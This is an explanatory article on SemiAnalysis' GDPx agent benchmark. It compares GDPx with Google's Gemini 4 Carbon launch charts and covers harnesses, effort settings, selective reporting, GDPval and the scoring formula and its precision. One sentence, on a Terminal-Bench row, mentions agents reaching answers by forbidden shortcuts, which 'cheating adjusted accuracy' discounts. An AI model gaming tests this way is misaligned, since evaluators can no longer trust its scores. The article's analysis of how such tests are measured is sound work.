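# GDPx and the benchmark charts AI developers publish at launch, November 2026

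## AI agents, benchmarks and the companies involved

GDPx tests how well AI agents carry out difficult professional tasks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that mainly studies computer chips and data centres, published it at the start of November 2026. On 28 October, Google had announced a new AI model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with charts that showed it ahead of its rivals on many tests. Franzen (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, called those results industry-leading at the time. On SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, however, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0 out of 100, and Carbon scored 10.9.

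The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Carbon came second on GDPx, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) called it a real improvement for Google in *GDPx*, the post that launched the test. Google was also not alone in ranking Carbon first. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, did the same on its general index of model ability in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The puzzle is mostly the size of the numbers, and it comes partly from how people read them. A GDPx score is an average of grades across 11 fields of work, so Opus 5.5's score of 12.0 does not mean that it finished 12% of the tasks, although Kan and colleagues write the score with a percent sign.

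### Agents and the tests for them

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to a request. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or files. The model reads the task, picks an action, checks the result and picks the next action, until it judges the work finished or reaches a limit. For example, Google's Chrome team used an earlier Gemini 4 model to separate the browser's core webpage handling from an old folder of roughly 6 million lines of code. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) summarises Google's account, in which the work took weeks rather than the months the team would have expected. Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps.

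A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, used to compare models. For example, the software company Zapier has one that tests whether agents can complete assignments across several business applications. Although every model gets the same tasks and the same rule, differences in score often reflect the testing conditions as well as differences between the models. Two of these conditions matter throughout the comparison of GDPx with Google's charts.

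A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits during a test. When Artificial Analysis compared coding agents on 28 October, it ran Carbon in Google's Antigravity CLI and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The results therefore apply to each pairing of model and harness, and Carbon may perform differently in other software.

The other is the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model may do before and while it acts. In the same comparison, Carbon ran at "high" and Opus 5.5 at "max". These labels do not form a common scale, so the difference was not necessarily a handicap for Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that "high" was the highest setting Google offered on Argon, Carbon's predecessor. Gemini 4 Neon, which followed Carbon, has four levels, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier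 AI Model* (2026). A model generally generates more text at higher effort, which costs more, so a score is hard to interpret without its effort setting.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) give Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of work done in a terminal, as an example in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. This is debatable, because a month earlier Artificial Analysis was still using the benchmark to tell leading models apart, and none of them was near full marks. With several new models arriving in a month, though, a benchmark can saturate quickly.

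GDPx launched with 88 points of headroom, the distance between the best current score and the maximum. Kan and colleagues consider this its most notable feature, because the best model already scores above the halfway mark on many benchmarks when they launch, which leaves little room to measure later progress. The argument has limits, because tasks that every model fails, like tasks that every model passes, don't show which model is better. Tasks can also be hard for bad reasons, such as vague instructions or a grading rule that rejects good answers. SemiAnalysis says in its launch post that many popular benchmarks are difficult because their tasks are unfair, and that making a task hard for the right reasons requires real expertise in the field. It worked with 14 specialist companies to get that expertise, and together they produced 206 tasks.

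### SemiAnalysis

Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis in 2020. The firm studies semiconductors and the physical infrastructure of AI, including the supply of graphics processors, the plans of companies that design their own chips, and the economics of data centres. *SemiAnalysis Acquires Citrini* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the firm as an important reference for chip executives and institutional investors. SemiAnalysis earns money from newsletter subscriptions. Both of its GDPx reports are labelled as paid posts, but the leaderboard is open to anyone. In September 2026 it bought Citrini Research, an investment-research firm with about 260,000 newsletter subscribers, for an undisclosed price. Earlier that year, Citrini had shaken software shares with a scenario in which AI eliminates white-collar jobs faster than the economy can adjust.

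The choice of subjects for GDPx fits a firm with that readership. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use the most capable models profitably, so they chose fields on that basis rather than following the make-up of gross domestic product, as the name might suggest. The test covers chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The selection depends on a forecast of where money will be made, which a reader who works in insurance has no particular reason to share.

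Before GDPx, SemiAnalysis had built benchmarks for hardware. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), released in August 2026, is a free, open-source test of how well different chips handle the long, many-turn sessions that coding agents generate. It extends InferenceX, which is named after inference, the industry's word for running a trained model. InferenceX runs every day on more than 15 types of chip to find the best trade-off between the speed of each response and the total work a machine completes. Judging the quality of a legal or biological task requires different expertise, which is presumably another reason the firm relied on outside partners for the content of GDPx.

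The firm also has dealings with the companies it ranks. *SemiAnalysis Founder: Inference May Overtake Oil as the World's Largest Market* (Long, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a podcast interview with Patel, reports that InferenceX depends on more than $50 million worth of donated hardware and that Google and OpenAI are among the donors. SemiAnalysis is also a heavy customer of Anthropic. *SemiAnalysis's Latest Interview* (Zhang, 2026), also in Chinese, covers another interview, in which Patel said that the firm's team of 90 had been spending on AI at a rate of less than $100,000 a year in November 2025. He said the annual rate rose to $4 million by the end of January, as staff took up Claude Code, and to $11 million by the summer.

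These ties are not evidence that anyone biased the test. They are to all three companies whose models took the top places at launch, so it is hard to say which company a bias would have favoured. If the firm had a public leaning, it was against Google, since earlier in 2026 it had published a newsletter predicting the demise of Gemini. Kan and colleagues had taken that prediction back by late November, writing, "Clearly we were wrong."

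### The models

The first version of the GDPx leaderboard listed twenty models. Most of the argument concerns the models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and these models' names are easy to mix up.

Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, which don't indicate rank. Argon came first, and Carbon followed four weeks later. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Carbon as the company's strongest model, with particular strength in cybersecurity and "long horizon" work, meaning tasks that take an agent many steps. Neon is newer than Carbon, but TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* places it in the middle of the family, between Carbon and Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday work. Google says that Neon completes tasks three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost.

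Anthropic's models are all named Claude. Opus 5.5 led GDPx at launch. Fable is a separate, more expensive line. SemiAnalysis tested Fable 5.1 for its first leaderboard, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about a week after that leaderboard appeared, so remarks about "Fable" from early and late November refer to different models. By Franzen's figures, the standard price of Fable 5.2 per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill) is twice Carbon's. Franzen cautions that a model with cheap tokens can still cost more to run if it needs more tokens, retries or corrections to finish the job.

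Model names in OpenAI's GPT-6 line combine a version number with a word for the type of model. Astra is the most capable type. Sol comes close to it at a much lower price, and Luna is cheaper still. Version numbers change quickly. Artificial Analysis reported at the end of September that GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. GPT-6 Astra was the version of Astra available when GDPx appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, in time for the second GDPx report.

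The rest of the leaderboard included Meta's Muse models, Grok from Elon Musk's xAI, and several models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Chronology

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users |
| 13 October | Google makes Argon generally available |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users, and publishes its benchmark charts |
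| 1 November | SemiAnalysis launches GDPx, in a post dated 2 November |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | Google makes Carbon generally available |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 26 November | SemiAnalysis publishes its second GDPx report |

Press accounts give different dates for Argon because Google launched it twice. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a Google post of 30 September, announced the model as "rolling out soon", and *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) covered it the next morning. Two weeks later, a second Google post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) but with a different subtitle, announced that the model was available to developers, businesses and consumers. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), treated this as the release and placed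 it on a Wednesday, but Google's post is dated Tuesday 13 October.

Carbon followed the same pattern. Google announced it on 28 October and opened it to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). In between, only selected users had access, including cybersecurity defenders in a restricted Google programme called Fairwind. Neon, by contrast, began to reach paying users when Google announced it on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

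SemiAnalysis later wrote that it had launched the GDPx test on 1 November, but the launch post is dated 2 November. The difference is probably due to time zones, since the post is timestamped 2 a.m. UTC, when it was still the evening of 1 November in the United States.

SemiAnalysis tested Carbon before its general release, so for more than a week most readers who saw Google's charts and the GDPx score side by side could not check them by trying the model on their own work. Kan and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that it would be interesting to see what people made of Carbon once they could use it. Fable 5.2 came out the day before Carbon's general release and soon took first place on Artificial Analysis's general index from Carbon, which had held it since its announcement.

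## How developers build the benchmark charts they publish at launch

A launch chart is the table or graph of benchmark scores that a developer publishes when it releases a model. The developer chooses the tests, the rival models and the source of every number, so a chart can make the developer's model look better than it is even if each figure is accurate.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes tables of results for several Gemini 4 models on a single page. Carbon's table compares it with Argon and three models from rival companies, and Carbon has the best score in 14 of 17 rows. Neon's table compares it with only two rivals, and Neon has the best score in 16 of 19 rows. Argon's chart of 13 October was less one-sided. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, counted Argon alone in first place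 on 13 of 19 rows, tied on one and behind on five.

These are nine of the rows in Carbon's table, including the three it did not win:

| Test | Google's category | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Index v5.0 | General capabilities | 59 | 50 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| Vals Index v2.2 | General capabilities | 70.4% | 69.2% | 65.0% | 70.2% | — |
| SWE-sweep | Agentic coding | 9.6% | — | 9.5% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
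| FrontierSWE 2 | Agentic coding | 61.2% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| OSWorld-2.1 | Computer use | 81.5% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 76.8% |
| AutomationBench | Knowledge work | 53.9% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
| Chartography | Multimodal understanding | 72.5% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 66.3% | 46.2% |
| GraphWalks | Long context | 96.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| RiemannBench | Science and math | 72.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |

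Astra and Opus 5.5 beat Carbon on FrontierSWE 2, and Opus 5.5 beat it by almost six points on OSWorld-2.1. On RiemannBench, Carbon tied with Astra and scored four points below its predecessor.

A count of wins gives Carbon's 24-point lead over Astra on GraphWalks the same weight as its 0.1-point lead on SWE-sweep. Three of the 14 wins are by one point or less over the nearest rival company. Google's table has no margins of error. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a rough idea of their size, with a margin of about two points either side of each leading score. If scores on SWE-sweep and the Vals Index are even roughly as noisy, Carbon's wins there are effectively ties.

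### Choosing the tests and the rivals

Google dropped five tests between Carbon's table and Neon's, which came three weeks later. The evidence that it did so to remove unfavorable results is weak. The five included both tests on which a rival company had beaten Carbon, but Carbon had won the other three. Google also added FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test on which Neon lost to Opus 5.5 by 46.2% to 47.3%. Its table for Hydrogen, the fast model in the family, also includes OSWorld-2.1, on which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wins by 83.9% to 77.6%.

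Some omissions from Google's table for Carbon favoured the company. On launch day Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 5.5 led Carbon by 56% to 51% on an earlier version of FrontierCode, and that Carbon trailed models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Google included neither result. But it also left out HLE-Diamond, a reasoning test on which Artificial Analysis had ranked Carbon first. Every chart leaves out most of the dozens of benchmarks in use, so a few missing results are not enough to establish a motive.

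The choice of rivals matters just as much. Neon's table includes Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol but leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that those were the two models ranked above Neon on its index at the time. If the table had included them, Neon would have placed third in the top row instead of first. Google could reasonably answer that Neon is a mid-priced model and belongs beside mid-priced rivals. That explains why the table leaves out Fable 5.2 better than it explains why the table includes Opus 5.5, which cost almost twice as much per task as Neon when Artificial Analysis tested both as coding agents.

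Google's table for Carbon likewise had no Chinese models. It shows Carbon winning *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, but in Artificial Analysis' later ranking on that test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% and Carbon scored 65.2%.

### Whose figures appear

Developers rarely run every test on every model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for a model Google released in May, sets out where the numbers came from. The default for a rival was the score that the rival's own developer had published. Google departed from this default often:

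- It copied some scores from the leaderboards of independent testers, such as Vals for a finance test and Artificial Analysis for a test of office work.
- The academic authors of Toolathlon, a test of tool use, supplied the scores for Google's models themselves.
- Google ran some tests only on its own models, and others on one chosen rival as well. On a long-document test called MRCR v2, it ran every model itself.

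Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes the same default for an earlier model, so the practice was already established. Google may have changed it for Gemini 4, but the newer tables still mix sources. The Stochastic Parrot found that Google had run Argon's own score on ten of the 19 rows in its chart.

The Chartography row in Carbon's table is an example. Chartography tests whether a model can read specialised graphics such as survival curves and contour maps. The data company Surge AI made the benchmark and publishes a public ranking for it in *DAYJOB*, a page that collects several of the company's benchmarks. The ranking had Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. Google's table has the same three numbers, so Google almost certainly copied them. Google's table omits that Surge had run Argon at "high" effort and the other two at "max".

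Carbon's score of 72.5% was not in that ranking, which Argon still led. Either Google ran the test itself or Surge tested Carbon privately before the launch. Google's table does not show which, or why Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%, 20 points below Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Three weeks later Google reused the 66.3% for Opus 5.5 in Neon's table. This time Google's model lost, scoring 73.5% to GPT-6.2 Sol's 75.1%.

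Copied scores can also go out of date. When Google first announced Argon, Artificial Analysis scored both it and GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. Google's table for Carbon, published four weeks later, gives Argon 50 and Astra 57. The scores probably changed because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index, which the table cites as v5.0. No one has reported a change to either model. Google used the newer score for Argon even though it was lower.

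### Harness, effort and attempts

The largest distortions probably come from the harness. Google's table for Neon shows this unusually clearly, because it gives results for SWE-sweep, a coding test, under two of them:

| Model | Provider harness | Mini-SWE harness |
|---|---|---|
| Neon | 39.0% | 12.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 10.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 8.3% | 11.6% |

"Provider harness" presumably means the software that each model's own developer supplies, while Mini-SWE is a simple harness common to all three. Neon leads Sol by about 31 points in the first column and by just over one in the second, so a reader who saw only the first would think Google far ahead in this kind of coding, while the second suggests the two models are close to equal. Both tests are valid. The first is relevant to customers who plan to use Google's software, and the second is probably more relevant to those who have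 built their own harness. Carbon's table has a single row for SWE-sweep, in which Opus 5.5 again scores 3.6%. This suggests that Google used Mini-SWE for that chart and gave up any benefit from its own harness.

Google was less generous on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it published the more favorable to Carbon of two Artificial Analysis results. The row in Carbon's table, which Google labels as Artificial Analysis' data, shows Carbon beating Opus 5.5 by 65.2% to 59.6%. In Artificial Analysis' comparison of coding agents from the same day, both models ran in their developers' own harnesses. Carbon scored 64% on the same benchmark there and came second, apparently to Opus 5.5. If so, Opus 5.5 scored at least four points higher than in Google's table.

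OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar disagreement over Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June 2026. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) compares the scores from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's scores for the same Claude models. OpenAI reported 84.3 for Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic reported 88.0. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 78.9 and 82.7. Mythos 5 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.5 points using OpenAI's score and by less than one point using Anthropic's.

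OpenAI's score for Claude Opus 4.8 matches the one on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so OpenAI did not necessarily treat Claude unfairly. But OpenAI's score for its own GPT-5.5 was 88.0, whereas the leaderboard lists that model at 83.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. OpenAI seems to have used the public score for its rival's model and a higher, private score for its own, so the difference between the two partly reflects different test conditions.

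Effort settings raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In the notes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google said it reported rivals at their maximum reasoning setting whenever such a score was available, which is fair to them. But Google's own models don't all have the same settings. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, points out that Carbon stops at "high" while Neon and Hydrogen also have "xhigh". When he asked Hydrogen to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it used 5,311 tokens at "high" and 31,477 at "xhigh", and the cost rose from 4 cents to 24. Google printed Neon's "xhigh" score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. At "high", Neon only matched Carbon. More effort doesn't always help. On GDP.pdf, another test run by Artificial Analysis, Neon scored 33.4% at "high" and 28.0% at "xhigh".

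The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. Google's scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash were "pass@1" unless it noted otherwise, which means they measure the chance of success on a single attempt. For some tests, Google ran the whole set five times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of luck without raising the expected score. Counting the best of five attempts would raise it a great deal. If an agent has a 40% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Running several agents together can also raise a score. In OpenAI's chart for GPT-5.6, an "Ultra" mode that uses a team of agents scored 91.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.8 for the ordinary version of the same model.

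### What the notes disclose

According to the notes column in Google's tables, the OSWorld-2.1 scores cover only an "offline subset" of the test, and the GraphWalks scores cover only inputs between 256,000 and 1 million tokens. GraphWalks tests how well a model traces connections through a very long list, and very long inputs are a traditional strength of Gemini models. In May, Google noted that the million-token version of MRCR v2 did not fit into the other companies' models. The Terminal-Bench 4.1 row in Neon's table gives "cheating adjusted accuracy", which presumably withholds credit when an agent reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut. Neon scored 0.6 points lower than Opus 5.5 on that row.

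The tables omit the effort setting for each model and the number of runs behind each score. Developers usually give these details, or a link to them, in a model card, the document that describes how they built and tested a model. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Argon, dated 13 October, but none for Neon or for Carbon, which had been on general sale for almost two weeks.

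### GDPval

The most obvious difference between Google's charts and those of its rivals is GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI published in September 2025. Kan and colleagues call it, together with the versions derived from it, the most popular general-purpose benchmark still in use at model launches, citing Anthropic's launch pages for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6. Google reported a derived version, GDPval-AA, for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, but its later tables for Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen have no GDPval row. Terminal-Bench, by contrast, appeared in the charts of all three companies during 2026, though in different versions.

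*GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI made 220 of them public, five for each occupation. The model receives a request, usually with reference files, and has to return a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides.

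The grading is pairwise, meaning that judges choose the better of two pieces of work. In GDPval, one piece is by the model and the other is by a human professional. The judges are experts in the same occupation as the professional. They don't know which piece is which, and they may declare a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, scored 47.6%.

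SemiAnalysis thinks GDPval is now "woefully inadequate". It argues that agents hardly existed when OpenAI designed the test, and that this shaped the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues concede part of the point, since each task is a single exchange in which the model gets full instructions and returns one product. The model does not have to discover what the client really wants, revise a draft after criticism or keep a project on course for several days. Those abilities separate a good agent from a good writer of documents, so a test that leaves them out will show little of the difference between Carbon and Opus 5.5.

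The historical claim is too strong, because OpenAI had put an agent into ChatGPT two months before it published GDPval, and programmers were already using Claude Code. Artificial Analysis has also fixed some of GDPval's design flaws in GDPval-AA, which gives models a terminal and a web browser and lets them work on the public tasks over many steps. It compares the models' work with each other's, so scores can keep rising after the models have overtaken the human professionals. These changes don't make the tasks longer or messier, and SemiAnalysis is right that a better harness cannot fix an easy task.

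GDPval is still worth keeping because it is one of the few tests that compare models directly with working professionals, which is the comparison most employers want. With a year of results, readers can follow progress from one generation of models to the next. GDPval also covers government, real estate and insurance, which GDPx deliberately leaves out. SemiAnalysis was launching a competing product when it criticized GDPval, and GDPx would be a poor replacement for anyone who wants to know about ordinary office work. However, GDPval's public tasks can end up in the data developers use to train new models, and this weakness grows as the tasks age.

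### Research on selective reporting

Selective reporting is hard to study from outside because researchers need the scores that developers don't publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) got around this problem by studying Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The paper analysed about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best version's score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

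Testing several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score raises that score even if all the versions are equally good, because each result contains some luck and the developer keeps the luckiest. The companies also received unequal amounts of data from the site. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. The site's operators disputed the findings and argued that a developer is not treated unfairly when another submits more versions.

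A launch chart allows the same kind of selection among tests. Suppose a developer runs 30 benchmarks and its model comes first on 14 of them. If the developer publishes those 14 and three others, the chart will show the model leading on 82% of tests, although it led on 47% of those run. Google's chart for Carbon has the same proportions. There is no evidence that Google selected tests this way, but the chart cannot rule it out. It would help to have a list of tests that the developer committed to before it knew the results, rather than a longer list of wins.

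### Why developers test their own models

Developers have sound reasons to run the tests themselves. Customers want scores on the day of a launch, and public rankings take time to catch up, as Surge's did with Carbon. A developer also knows how to get the best from its model. If customers will use Carbon or Neon in Antigravity, a score from a bare common harness is a poor guide to what they are buying. When Google runs every model on a test itself, as it did with MRCR v2, the conditions may well be more consistent than in a row that mixes numbers from several sources.

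In a talk published by AI Engineer, an independent tester described how a developer reran the tester's benchmark and published much higher results. The developer had switched on its own "compaction" feature, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. The tester's team had not used that feature for any of the models it tested. The developer could say that customers get compaction too, but it would be unfair to show its new score next to rivals' old scores, which were measured without compaction.

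Early access for outsiders solves part of the problem, and Google gave it to Artificial Analysis before releasing Carbon. Another worry is that a developer could see the test questions and train on them. Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in August in which neither side has to trust the other. The outside evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. Google hopes this will suit cybersecurity tests and government bodies, whose questions must not leak. The two sides would still have to agree on a harness and an effort setting.

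## How a GDPx score is calculated and how precise it is

SemiAnalysis wrote the 206 GDPx tasks with its 14 specialist partners and checked the results. Kan and colleagues name each partner on the GDPx website. Nine of the 11 fields, which they call domains, depend on a single partner:

| Domain | Partners | Share of the total score per partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 3.0% |
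| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 4.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | 9.1% |
| Biology | LatchBio | 9.1% |
| Finance | Living Context | 9.1% |
| Legal | Chakra | 9.1% |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | 9.1% |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | 9.1% |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | 9.1% |
| Alignment | Fleet | 9.1% |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | 9.1% |

Quant trading is buying and selling securities using mathematical models. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend.

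### The choice of domains

In their second report, Kan and colleagues argue that the price of the best models justifies choosing domains by expected AI revenue and leaving out fields such as government and real estate. They think many tasks already do not justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, and that this will be true of more tasks as models become more capable and more expensive. An insurer sorting routine claims can use a cheap model and would gain little from a better one, while a trading firm might pay almost any price for a slightly better strategy. If the purpose is to track the most capable models, it makes sense to test them on work for which someone would buy them.

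Kan and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to choose domains by their share of gross domestic product or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They criticise both GDPval and Agent's Last Exam, another broad test, for this. The disagreement is about what a general benchmark is for. A labour economist who wants to know how many jobs AI could affect needs the occupations that employ the most people, whether or not those employers would pay for Fable.

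The revenue argument also supports the choice of domains better than it supports their weights. Each domain counts for one eleventh of the score, although software engineering is surely a much larger market for AI than materials science, and alignment has few paying customers outside the AI companies. SemiAnalysis could answer that nobody can forecast revenue well enough to set exact weights, and that equal weights are simple to check and leave the firm less room to adjust the formula after seeing the results. But equal weights make the total a poor guide to where the revenue is, and a company interested in one field will find that field's score more useful.

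### Attempts and grades

Each model attempts every task three times, which makes 618 attempts per model and more than 12,000 for the twenty models on the first leaderboard. GDPx averages the three grades, which is much stricter than counting only the best one. An agent with a 12% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 12 on average, but about 32 if only its best attempt at each task counted.

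The grading rule depends on the domain. Binary grading gives a task full credit or none, while partial grading gives credit for the share of requirements met. The legal and finance domains use binary grading by default, though SemiAnalysis can also calculate partial grades for them.

The grading rule can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a legal task (not one from GDPx) requires an agent to draft a contract that meets 20 requirements. A draft that meets 19 of them gets 95 under partial grading and zero under binary grading. If the agent has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its average partial grade would be 90. Its chance of meeting all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so its average binary grade would be about 12. In practice the two averages would be closer together, because mistakes tend to come in groups. An agent may miss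 five requirements in a draft where it misreads the client's instructions, and none in the next.

Binary grading is reasonable where one mistake makes the work useless. A client cannot safely sign a contract that names the wrong party, however good the other clauses are. The drawback is that a near miss gets the same grade as an empty file. If an agent improves from meeting 10 requirements to meeting 19 but still misses one or more, its score will not change.

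### The formula

SemiAnalysis averages the grades in four steps:

1. It averages a model's three attempts at each task.
2. It averages the tasks written by each partner.
3. It averages the partners in each domain.
4. It averages the 11 domains.

In symbols, with grades between 0 and 1:

GDPx score = 100 × (1/11) Σ_d (1/P_d) Σ_p (1/n_p) Σ_t (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/3

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the grades for the three attempts at task t, n_p is the number of tasks from partner p, and P_d is the number of partners in domain d. The sums run over the tasks of each partner, the partners in each domain and the 11 domains.

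Suppose one of the three chip-design partners wrote eight tasks, and a model succeeds on two of its three attempts at one of them, for a task grade of 2/3. Dividing that grade by eight tasks, then by three partners, then by 11 domains, and multiplying by 100 gives about 0.25 points on the final score. In a domain with a single partner and eight tasks, the same result would add about 0.76 points.

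So a task's weight depends on which partner wrote it and how many tasks that partner supplied. A chip-design partner counts for 1/33 of the total whether it wrote five tasks or fifty. This prevents a partner with many tasks from dominating its domain, or a domain with many tasks from dominating the test. But when a partner supplied only a short list, a few of its tasks can change the score a lot.

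### Why 12.0 does not mean 12% of tasks

Several news reports presented the score as a completion rate. The Turkish article *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026) said that Claude Opus 5.5 had completed only 12% of the tasks.

Even if every task had the same weight and binary grading, a score of 12% would show only the share of attempts that succeeded. A model could get that score by completing 25 of the 206 tasks every time, or by completing 74 of them once in three tries. The difference would matter to a business, because the first model is reliable on a narrow range of work, while the second can do three times as many tasks but needs someone to check every result.

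Partial grading can also make the score differ from the completion rate, because a model can earn points on tasks it doesn't finish. The tasks have unequal weights, so a model will score above its completion rate if it does well on tasks from partners with short lists, and below it if it does well on tasks from partners with long lists. A model that scores 12.0 could therefore have completed more or less than 12% of the tasks.

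Finance and law lower the overall scores because, as Kan and colleagues write, "basically every model scores exactly 0" in these two domains. If Opus 5.5 scored zero in both, its overall score of 12.0 implies an average of 14.7 across the other nine (12.0 × 11/9). On the same assumption, Carbon's 10.9 implies 13.3. A model with full marks in the other nine domains and zero in these two would score 81.8.

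Two columns of zeros cannot change the ranking, but they shrink the differences between models' scores by 18%, because two elevenths of the test cannot distinguish current models. SemiAnalysis can defend the columns as room for later progress. But the first model to complete a few legal tasks reliably will gain several points at once, and readers may mistake this gain in one field for a general improvement.

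### How precise the score is

The leaderboard shows scores to one decimal place, which is more precise than 206 tasks can support. An average domain has about 19 tasks. If a model solves one more binary task there on all three attempts, the domain score rises by about 5.3 points and the GDPx score by about 0.5. Opus 5.5's lead of 1.1 points over Carbon is therefore equivalent to solving a little more than two additional tasks of this kind.

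The 206 tasks are a sample of all the tasks that the partners could have written, and another sample would have given a different score. The standard error is the usual measure of how different. Treating the tasks as 206 independent items, each either solved or failed, with a success rate of 12%, gives:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 206) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

With the usual margin of two standard errors either way, Opus 5.5 could plausibly have scored from about 7.5 to 16.5 on another set of similar tasks.

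The standard error of 2.3 points is a rough figure because it relies on several simplifications. Partial grades usually vary less than grades of zero and one, which reduces the true error. Averaging three attempts also reduces it if the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Unequal domains increase the error. For example, if five domains had eight tasks each and the other six shared the remaining 166, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. Tasks from the same partner may also resemble each other, so a model that fails one tends to fail the rest. This would increase the error because 19 similar tasks provide less information than 19 different ones. A reasonable guess for the standard error is between two and three points.

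Repeating the test on the same tasks would change the score less. Under the same simplifications, the standard error from chance variation between attempts is at most about 1.3 points for a model that scores 12, and close to zero if the model either always solves or always fails each task. More attempts would reduce only this part of the error, so SemiAnalysis would need more tasks to find out how well a score carries over to other work.

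The difference between two models' scores is more precise than the error on each score suggests, because both models are tested on the same tasks. If the partners happened to write an unusually hard set, both scores would fall, and much of the effect would cancel out in the difference. Only tasks on which the models get different results contribute to that difference.

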